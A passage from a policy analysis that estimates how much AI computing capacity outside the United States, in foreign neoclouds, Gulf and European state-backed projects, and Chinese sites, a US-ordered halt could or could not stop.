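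Because its stock is listed in the United States, Nebius has to publish accounts and follow US securities law, but American regulators can't use those rules to shut down a cluster in Europe. The New Jersey site gives the US government more leverage. If Washington wanted Nebius to stop work at its data center in Mäntsälä, Finland, which Nebius said in 2024 it would expand to 75 megawatts, Washington could threaten the company's US business. Nebius would then have to choose between its American and European businesses. It might well choose the American one, because the Microsoft contract is worth so much, but the Finnish or Dutch government might press it not to.

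Nscale is in a similar position. More than half of the chips in its original four-site contract are planned for Texas, and like Nebius, it depends on Nvidia for new chips. These neoclouds are therefore legally but not commercially independent. Most would probably cooperate in a short halt to protect their American business. They would have less reason to cooperate in a long halt if Microsoft stopped paying them and Nvidia stopped selling to them, because they would have much less American business left to protect. The estimates that follow assume no voluntary cooperation, so they may understate how much computing would stop at first.

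### Foreign neocloud capacity without a US tenant

The table combines the US-owned sites abroad with the non-US neocloud sites that have usable figures. It leaves out Chinese and state-backed operators, Nusajaya, and announced hyperscaler sites with no estimate of AI compute. Capacity is in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Site | Chip owner | Tenant | Running | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
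| Waltham Cross, Britain | Google | Google itself | 124 | 124 |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle (likely) | Unknown | 84 | 84 |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) | 51 | 51 |
| Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | Unknown | 46 | 46 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32 | 541 |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale (likely) | Microsoft (likely) | 0 | 265 |
| Loughton, Britain | Nscale | Microsoft | 0 | 58 |

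Only two of the non-US neocloud sites, Melbourne and Sines, are running. Melbourne has no known US tenant and accounts for 59 percent of their combined capacity. Once Nscale finishes its three sites, Melbourne's share will drop to 5 percent.

Neither figure is a good estimate for foreign neoclouds as a whole, because a contract with Microsoft attracts press coverage, while a neocloud that rents a few thousand chips to local businesses may never appear on a list. The table also leaves out Nebius's European sites because there are no comparable figures for them.

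A rough total indicates how much is missing. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe together own less than 4.3 percent of the world's AI compute. Some of that compute is in the United States, but neoclouds elsewhere, such as Firmus, add to the total. If non-US neoclouds have 2 to 4 percent of the world's AI compute at sites outside the United States, they had 400,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents there at the end of 2025, compared with 78,000 at the two sites now running.

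If the unlisted sites have US tenants as often as the two listed ones, about 60 percent of foreign neocloud capacity has no US tenant. If none of the unlisted sites do, the figure is about 95 percent. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, because small sites are more likely to serve many local customers. If the three Nscale sites reach their planned size and nothing else changes, the share with no US tenant will fall to between 5 and 47 percent.

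### How far rented capacity changes the American share

Among the sites in the table, US companies own 77 percent of the capacity now running, or 86 percent if the chips that Microsoft rents at Sines are included. At the planned sizes, US companies would own 22 percent of the capacity but would own or rent 96 percent. Almost all of that gap comes from Microsoft's decision to rent at three sites. The 22 percent is too low as a forecast, because the table includes Nscale's plans but not what Google, Microsoft and Amazon intend to build for themselves.

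Counting rented capacity has a smaller effect on the American share of all AI compute outside the United States and China. The central estimate from chip sales was that hyperscalers and CoreWeave together own about 52 percent of that compute. The whole region has 18 percent of world capacity. Foreign neoclouds have perhaps 2 to 4 of those 18 percentage points, and US companies rent somewhere between 5 and 40 percent of the neoclouds' portion. Adding this rented capacity would raise the American share by at most about 9 percentage points, to between 52 and 61 percent.

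The three Nscale sites may not raise the overall share much further. Their planned total is 864,000 H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of all AI compute outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. But if that compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will be more than six times as large by the end of 2027, and the Nscale sites will make up about 4 percent of it.

Renting matters most at the largest sites. Only Sines and Narvik, of the sites in the table, would pass the current threshold for a frontier-scale site (about 147,500 H100-equivalents), and Nscale owns or likely owns the chips at both. If a halt has to last longer than Microsoft's leases, or if Microsoft stops paying, neither site can safely count as American.

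## State-backed operators in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

Many governments outside the United States are also paying for AI compute, often to depend less on American companies. Little of this capacity seems to be running yet, and none of the eight foreign sites in the earlier tally has a state-backed operator. Much more is planned, and the largest project is in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are due to run the first part for an Emirati firm.

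### What "sovereign AI" covers

"AI sovereignty" has no agreed meaning. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what companies sell under the label. Some people use it to mean self-sufficiency in AI, which the survey calls practically impossible for a country to achieve. Others mean more control over some parts of the supply chain, or just reliable access to foreign technology. The label can cover a national language model, a chip factory or a rule that keeps data inside a country.

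Nvidia counts sovereign AI as a sales category. Meinhardt and colleagues put these sales at roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of the company's revenue, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 15 percent of AI sales. The chips Nvidia sold in this category in 2025 make up about 6 percent of the world's AI compute. If all of them were outside the United States and China, they would be a third of the capacity there.

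Epoch AI found that companies own most of these projects. Many of the owners are telephone companies. A national operator typically installs Nvidia's chips in its existing data centers and runs them itself. Ooredoo in Qatar and Telconet in Ecuador are examples, and Deutsche Telekom opened an "industrial AI cloud" with Nvidia in late 2025. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such projects.

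A cluster that a national telephone company owns and runs is part of the capacity that US companies neither own nor operate. The US government can still affect how that capacity grows. Its export controls, for example, badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

However, the "sovereign" label alone doesn't show who could stop a cluster. The survey also lists Nscale as a seller of sovereign AI, although Microsoft is its main customer in Norway and Portugal. OpenAI has 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries program, and about half involve its Stargate data center projects. OpenAI offers governments access to its models on local machines, but not ownership of the models.

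### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about four times the IT power of Colossus 2. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the United States when the two countries' presidents unveiled it in May 2025 (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. G42 counts as state-backed because the UAE's national security adviser controls it and the state fund Mubadala is an investor, although Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake also own shares.

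The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

| Part of the campus | Builder | Owner of the chips | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42 | G42 (likely), Oracle or both | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE, other 800 MW | G42 | Not public | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
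| Remaining 4,000 MW | Group led by G42 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

All of Stargate UAE would count as American, because US companies are due to operate it. It isn't clear how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work. If Oracle runs the machines, an order to the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, would be enough to stop them, but if OpenAI runs them, stopping them would take a separate order to OpenAI.

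The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. In September 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing renting space or capacity on the campus, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). A year later, Reuters reported that the later phases would probably be spread around the country because of the Iran war, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 replied that work on the campus was going as planned.

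#### Who gets the chips

The division of chips between G42 and American companies has changed several times. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the US and UAE governments were negotiating a deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year through 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them and US companies building data centers in the country would get the rest, so American companies would own about 80 percent of the new capacity.

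Such a quota would be far larger than the campus could use at first. If all 500,000 chips were GB300s, they would add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly a third of the AI compute outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. They would also need about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power, but the campus was due to have only 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. For the next year or two, the campus's growth will therefore probably depend more on buildings and power than on the quota.

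The first export approvals, in October 2025, covered only American companies such as Oracle and left G42 out, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 received approval a month later for 35,000 GB300-class systems, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

In January 2026, G42's chief executive said the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts into operation. If a "system" is a single chip, 35,000 of them need only about 78 megawatts, so G42 would own less than half of the first phase and someone else, perhaps Oracle, would have to supply the rest. If a system is Nvidia's standard GB300 unit, which has two chips, they need about 156 megawatts. G42 could then own nearly all of the first phase, because the 200 megawatts may include cooling.

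Under the July 2026 US export rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can buy advanced chips without a license. So can UAE government agencies and eight US companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule doesn't extend this right to other state-owned corporations. It also doesn't divide the chips among the approved buyers, so it is unclear whether the one-fifth share still applies.

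#### What happens in April 2027

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply to the Commerce Department. G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarizes. Another option is to create a new corporate entity in the United States.

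The choice between these options could decide whether G42 counts as American. If a US company bought a majority of G42 and ran it from the United States, all its data centers would count toward the American total instead of the remainder, even though the chips stayed where they were. If G42 only set up an American holding company and the same people in Abu Dhabi kept running the clusters, the US government would have a clear legal entity to give orders to, but would be no more likely to get the machines shut down. A count based on headquarters could easily treat both outcomes the same way.

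G42 has already accepted some American supervision. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, it received a board seat and audit rights, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment. In February 2026, a US official told Congress that G42 had agreed to a monitoring system that would let American policymakers check whether its clusters were being used in violation of export rules. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an April statement in which the State Department described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" the system, so it may not have been far along. Even a finished system would only show the US government what the chips were doing, which would help verify a halt, but G42 would still have to carry out the halt.

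#### What is running, and who could stop it

Stargate UAE was probably not yet running in mid-November 2026. A November 17 press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026. Once full, this first part of the site would hold roughly 150,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the power figure includes cooling. The low end of that range is slightly above the current threshold for a frontier-scale site, and the high end is well above it.

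If OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster as planned, either could probably stop most of the work within hours. G42 or the Emirati government could also stop it by cutting the power. If G42 owns the chips, it would decide whether to restart the work. Because it has its own cloud business, Core42, it would be much better placed than an ordinary landlord to replace Oracle's software and find new users. But restarting would put its supply of American chips at risk. That would be a strong deterrent with 200 megawatts running and 4.8 gigawatts still to fill, and a weaker one once the campus was complete or if the halt ended chip sales anyway.

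### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a state fund with about $900 billion, set up the AI company HUMAIN in May 2025. HUMAIN aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. All the data centers in the country, including those with ordinary servers, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, so HUMAIN would have to build about four times that much in under five years to meet its 2030 target.

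HUMAIN's firm projects are smaller. In September 2026, it and the Saudi developer DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, HUMAIN invited bids for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh.

The financing also suggests that chips will arrive slowly. In November, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Of this, $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt of computing, and $293 million is for chips at about 25 megawatts of capacity. Under Epoch AI's cost assumptions, servers and networking for 25 megawatts would cost about $630 million, so the $293 million would cover less than half.

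HUMAIN's latest agreement with Nvidia is for up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an American customer that HUMAIN has not named. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the total at about 27,000 chips, starting with Blackwell Ultra in late 2026, followed by Rubin in 2027. That would be about 69,000 H100-equivalents if all were Blackwell Ultra and 240,000 if all were Rubin.

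An order to the American customer could at first stop about 60 percent of this capacity. If HUMAIN owns the chips, as companies that rent out capacity usually do, it would then be in a similar position to Nscale in Norway. But HUMAIN has state backing, so it could probably afford to keep its machines through a long dispute.

HUMAIN has reasons to avoid such a dispute. It plans to list its shares in both New York and Saudi Arabia by 2029, and Saudi Arabia lacks the favorable export status that the UAE received in July. One analyst Hancock quotes thinks HUMAIN wants outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

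### Europe

#### AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union has two programs for public AI compute. The 19 smaller sites, called AI factories, each give researchers and small companies access to up to 25,000 H100-equivalents. The larger AI gigafactories would each have at least 100,000 and could train leading models. The European Commission proposed five in April 2025, with a €20 billion fund to pay about a third of the cost.

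The gigafactories may be too small to count as frontier sites by the time they open. At their minimum size of 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would fall below even the current frontier threshold of about 147,500. With the factories at their maximum size and the gigafactories at their minimum, all 24 European sites would have a combined 975,000 H100-equivalents, about two thirds as much as Colossus 2. The budget leaves room for larger sites, though. If €20 billion is a third of the cost, each gigafactory would cost about €12 billion, while a minimum-size one would cost only a little over $3 billion under Epoch AI's assumptions.

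The Commission planned to open the formal call for gigafactory bids by the end of 2025 and then postponed it to 2026. In October 2025, Sieker recommended that policymakers ask bidders for evidence of customers when judging future proposals. Sieker thinks that because Europe has so few leading developers, a gigafactory should serve many companies with modest needs and offer them training and technical support as well as machines.

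That advice complicates a halt. A gigafactory would be easier to fill with one large American tenant, and an order to that tenant would stop most of the gigafactory's work. If it had hundreds of European customers instead, it would keep running, though mostly on work far from the frontier.

#### Ownership tiers in the proposed EU law

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require European ownership for some cloud services. It has four tiers, with stricter rules on ownership and location for more sensitive work (Huynh 2026, *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*). The act would largely exclude providers from outside the EU from the most sensitive uses. For everything else, the main requirement is to keep data in Europe, which an American company can meet with a data center in Frankfurt or Dublin.

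The law would therefore protect sensitive public services from an American order better than it would protect AI development. A ministry might move its records to a European provider, but a company training a large model could still use Microsoft or Google. Huynh expects American and Chinese companies to keep dominating the less sensitive market, because no European provider can yet serve it at the same scale. The law would probably have little direct effect on the American share of AI compute in Europe.

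#### American software under French ownership

Some European clouds use American technology without an American operator. S3NS, which the French defense and technology company Thales controls, runs on Google's cloud software. Bleu, a joint venture of the telephone company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues report that both have sought SecNumCloud status, France's highest security standard for cloud services. Other arrangements that the hyperscalers sell as "sovereign" differ greatly in what an American company could do after an order to halt.

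| Arrangement | Example | Who runs it | What the US company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with extra data controls | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Stop it directly |
| Separate European cloud with an American owner | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's EU-resident staff | Tell its staff to stop it, subject to EU and German law |
| American software under local ownership | Bleu and S3NS | French companies | Withhold updates and support |
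| Cloud with no outside connection | Malaysian systems based on Google's technology | The local company DNeX | Withhold updates and support |

Microsoft and Amazon could stop the clouds in the first two rows, but they might resist, because both have promised European customers to challenge in court any order to suspend services in Europe. The promise doesn't remove them from US jurisdiction, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, but with a court case, stopping the services could take weeks or months instead of hours. Amazon's separate cloud adds another difficulty, because its German subsidiaries and local staff would have to choose whether to obey their parent company or a European court.

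Bleu and S3NS fall outside the US share because French companies own and run them. Google and Microsoft still have some power over them as software suppliers, which takes effect more slowly than an operator's control but faster than a chip maker's influence. A cloud can usually run for a while without updates, but security flaws and faults accumulate. How long it would last depends on licenses and technical details that the companies don't publish. If the software needs regular contact with the supplier to keep working, the supplier could stop it much sooner.

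These clouds mainly exist to protect government and business data from foreign authorities. Neither company has published how many AI chips it has, but both probably have far too few to train a leading model. The clouds matter more as a design that others could copy at larger sites.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's main public AI computer, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 near Tokyo. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, runs it. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak 8-bit speed as H100s, so its capacity is about 4 percent of the frontier threshold. Japanese officials could keep it running whatever an American company did, but it is too small to replace much of the capacity at the hyperscalers' sites.

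South Korea's plans are much larger. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that the Korean government and four corporate groups would install more than 260,000 of its chips. Korean cloud companies such as Naver and Kakao would run the government's share of about 50,000. If those 50,000 are Blackwell chips of the kind CoreWeave has in Norway, they amount to about 127,000 H100-equivalents. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would own the other 210,000 chips for their own factories and services. This capacity is private, and much of it is for industrial uses such as chip production and robotics.

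No American operator has a part in the South Korean government's share of this plan, so ordering US cloud companies to stop would leave almost all of it in place. But South Korea is a US ally, and its government could join a halt by ordering its own companies to stop. That might be quicker than working through an American company, because South Korea has a few large domestic operators.

### One switch, two points of view

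A government that relies on an American operator risks losing access if the company or the US government stops the machines. OpenAI itself decided to shelve its Stargate project in Britain in 2026, and the US directive to Anthropic in June cut off users worldwide within hours. A country that ran its hospitals or tax office on such a service would have had little time to prepare. Local ownership is a reasonable precaution, even for a government that doesn't want to build dangerous AI.

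The precaution is expensive and often incomplete. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that most sovereignty products change how a country depends on US companies but do not end that dependence. They also say these products have given some local developers their first access to AI chips. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba as a hedge, so it has an alternative if the United States or China cuts off service. Huynh notes that this also exposes data there to both American and Chinese law.

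American operators abroad give the US government influence, and recent export rules favor them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. American cloud companies can now expand more easily in those five countries than local companies can.

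Washington would find it hard to use this influence more than once. If it stopped American-run data centers in allied countries against the wishes of the host governments, those governments would have strong reasons to replace the operators, and the next order would affect less capacity. They might replace the operators even if they only expected an order, which may explain why Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight one. Host governments that agreed with a halt would have less reason to object, and they could also stop the locally owned clusters that Washington can't.

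### Operating and planned capacity by operator

The final table converts the Gulf plans from megawatts to H100-equivalents using Colossus 2's ratio of about 1.2 million per gigawatt. Rubin chips could more than double those figures, while delays or power used for cooling would lower them. HUMAIN's row uses its 2030 target, which should include its Oxagon and Riyadh projects. US companies may run some of that capacity, because HUMAIN has partnerships with Amazon and xAI.

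More than half of the planned capacity in the table has no chosen operator. Most of it is in the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus, so G42's contracts for those phases will affect the American share far more than any European program will.

| Operator | Project | Running (thousands of H100-equivalents) | Planned (thousands of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | Stargate UAE | Probably none | 1,200 |
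| Undecided | Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | None | 4,800 |
| HUMAIN, perhaps with US partners | Saudi sites | No public figure | 2,300 |
| European hosts | 19 EU AI factories | No public total | Up to 475 |
| Undecided | Five EU AI gigafactories | None | At least 500 |
| French companies using US software | Bleu and S3NS | No public figure | No public figure |
| Japanese public research body | ABCI 3.0 | 6 | No public figure |
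| Korean cloud companies | South Korean government chips | No public figure | About 127 |

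## Chinese operators at home and abroad

Chinese companies own and operate almost all the AI compute in China, so a US order to American companies would leave it running. Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 18 percent, depending on what analysts count. Chinese companies also run data centers and rent capacity in other countries, and some of the rented capacity belongs to American companies that an order could cover.

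### Why China's share is 5, 10, 11 or 18 percent

| China's share | What it covers | Unit | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Computing speed | Left out |
| 11% | The same group of owners | Electrical power | Left out |
| 10% | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | Computing speed | Probably some |
| 18% | Chips that have ended up in China | Number of chips | Probably some |

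The 5 percent comes from Epoch AI's ownership estimates, which cover Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought openly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the same data but measures capacity in gigawatts, which puts the share at about 11 percent. Chinese-owned chips therefore use more than twice as much power as the world average for the same computing speed.

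The other two figures are for location: Epoch AI's 10 percent, based on customs and production data, and the Taiwanese news report's 18 percent, which counts a slow chip the same as a fast one. (By coincidence, 18 percent is also the share of AI compute, by speed, outside both the United States and China.)

Smuggled chips account for most of the gap between 5 and 10 percent, adding about three percentage points in Epoch AI's central estimate. Chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head add about one more, bringing the total to 9 percent. That addition is based on sales figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk's own total for chips inside China, 1.8 million H100-equivalents, is also about 9 percent of the world's AI compute, but much of its data comes from Epoch AI.

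The 10 percent figure is the most useful one for assessing a halt because it measures the computing that would continue in China. Smuggled chips would keep running after a US order, just as legally bought ones would. Chinese-run capacity in other countries has to be added separately.

If an order covered all AI work, even 10 percent might be too low an estimate of China's share. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly, but they have so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s for running finished models. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise China's share to about 15 percent. The lower figure is more appropriate for an order that targeted only training.

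### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these points and combined the results.

On the supply side, analysts collected smuggling allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch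 AI reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

To estimate the number from the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for chips that don't go through such sellers, which gave a total of 700,000 chips.

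The combined range is narrower than the range from either method because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results. This makes the estimate look somewhat more certain than it is, because both methods rely heavily on journalists' reports and probably count some of the same chips. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chinese public records are little help. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips by Chinese universities and research institutions over about half a year.

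Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS (2025) published a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips but 47 percent higher by computing speed, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest models. The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

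Given Epoch AI's range of estimates for smuggling, China's share of world AI compute could be about 7 to 14 percent. The owners of this compute may not be able to use all of it for large training runs, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips. If more chips were smuggled into China, fewer would have stayed in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, so the hyperscalers' share of capacity outside the United States and China would be higher.

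### Horinger and other large sites in China

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI, which published the study, had listed the site at 117,000 in September.

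The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings, but Cottier and Bye excluded the northern one because satellite images show far fewer cooling towers there. They found four finished buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. In three of them, blurred colors on the fans or water vapor above the towers suggested that the machines were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the operating capacity at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76 percent of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

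No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is about three quarters as fast as an H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 are about 2.5 times as fast. Horinger has less than half as much AI compute per megawatt as Colossus 2.

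Cottier and Bye concluded that Horinger has about 7 percent of the AI compute of Colossus 2. They used an older figure for the size of the American site, and the newest one lowers the ratio to 5.5 percent. Even the top of their range for Horinger is below the current frontier threshold of about 147,500. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 in early 2028, still below today's threshold.

After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's Bayin campus and another Huawei site at Wuhu. The search may have missed others. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

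DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, is building another large site in Inner Mongolia. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for the same chips at Horinger, 160,000 of them would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models and has no current plan to train models on them.

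If these estimates are right, China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents but probably no single frontier-scale site. A halt would leave Chinese developers with enough capacity to run models for many users. To match the scale of the largest American training runs, they would have to link several sites or train for much longer.

### Chinese cloud regions abroad

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also sell cloud services in other countries. In the Oxford census, the three ran 39 regions with AI chips. If they ran all 22 of the regions in China, they had 17 elsewhere, or 20 percent of the regions outside the United States and China. In the 775-project study, Chinese companies' share outside China is much smaller, at about 1 percent of the total investment value.

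The 20 percent figure probably overstates the three companies' share of AI compute, because it counts regions without regard to size. The earlier tally lists none of them as an owner at its foreign sites outside China. But an order to US companies would not cover these regions, whatever their size.

Huawei may not be able to expand its data centers abroad quickly with its own chips. It has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, Chinese cloud companies that want to grow abroad will depend mostly on American chips, which the US government can refuse to license.

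### DayOne Nusajaya

The largest gap in the data on foreign sites is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they were using 7 percent of its electricity, and that developers moved across the border to Johor, where land is cheap and power is plentiful. American and Chinese companies followed, and *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, citing The Wall Street Journal, names Microsoft and ByteDance among those spending billions of dollars there.

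Epoch AI's 96-site list ranks DayOne's Nusajaya campus fifth in the world by power, with 473 megawatts of IT power. In spring 2026, Epoch AI counted six buildings and 240 megawatts in operation. The 473-megawatt figure also includes four buildings that were due to open by October. It excludes the company's three oldest buildings on the campus because Epoch AI doesn't think they were built for large-scale AI. Data Center Map's *DayOne Nusajaya Tech Park Campus* lists their capacity as 69.5 megawatts.

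Epoch AI thinks the site uses Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips. The first two buildings, with 34,000 H100-equivalents and 50 megawatts of power, probably contain the H100s. If the other eight contain only B300s, they hold about 220,000. Nobody has published a chip count. If the chips are older models, the site has much less AI compute than listed.

DayOne is based in Singapore. GDS, a Chinese data center company, spun it out in 2025, according to Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya*. DayOne describes itself as a developer and operator of data centers, but it seems to run only the buildings. According to the investment research firm Sacra, it rents space wholesale to cloud providers and AI companies, which install their own clusters. DayOne would then be a landlord, so neither its Singaporean headquarters nor its Chinese origins would determine how the site is counted.

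How to count these chips depends on who owns and runs them, but Epoch AI lists the owner as unknown and names no user. The table shows the main possibilities.

| Owner and operator of the chips | User | How the capacity counts | What an order to US companies would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Chinese developer or others | American | Stop the work |
| Neocloud from another country | US company | Remainder | Stop the work until the neocloud finds a new customer |
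| Neocloud from another country | Chinese developer | Remainder | Nothing directly |
| Chinese company | Itself | Remainder | Nothing directly |

The last row is probably the least likely, at least for the B300s, because US rules restrict sales of such chips to Chinese companies but until recently generally allowed those companies to rent them. ChinaTalk mentions a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle but doesn't name the campus. Nusajaya is a plausible location because Oracle probably uses DayOne's buildings at Batam in Indonesia. But Epoch AI doesn't connect the cluster with Nusajaya either, and Johor has many other data centers.

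The American share of foreign capacity could differ by eight percentage points depending on who Nusajaya's undisclosed owner is. If AI compute outside the United States and China doubled in the first nine months of 2026, it reached about 7.2 million H100-equivalents by early October, and Nusajaya would be 8 percent of that.

### Chinese tenants of US-run sites

When a Chinese developer rents capacity abroad from an American cloud company, the US government can stop the developer's work there by giving an order to the company, without any cooperation from China. An order to Microsoft would stop OpenAI's work at a rented site in the same way. The capacity the Chinese developer rents already counts as American, so adding it to China's total would count it twice.

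#### The legal position

In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that US export controls generally permitted such rentals, as long as providers observed restrictions on certain uses and checked customers against sanctions lists. That changed on November 19, when an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries.

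According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center if the shipper knows the data center will provide "significant" computing capacity to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A license is also needed if the company is from another country under a US arms embargo or from Macau. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later transfers of the same chips.

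BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, or roughly half a percent of a frontier-scale site. Data centers that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites.

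Data centers that already provide this much capacity to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The penalty is mainly the loss of future chips, so a company that expects to need no more American chips would have less reason to comply, though it might face other penalties. Morrison Foerster also mentions a "commercial recommender exception", apparently for systems that choose content or products for users. This could matter for ByteDance, whose business depends heavily on recommending videos.

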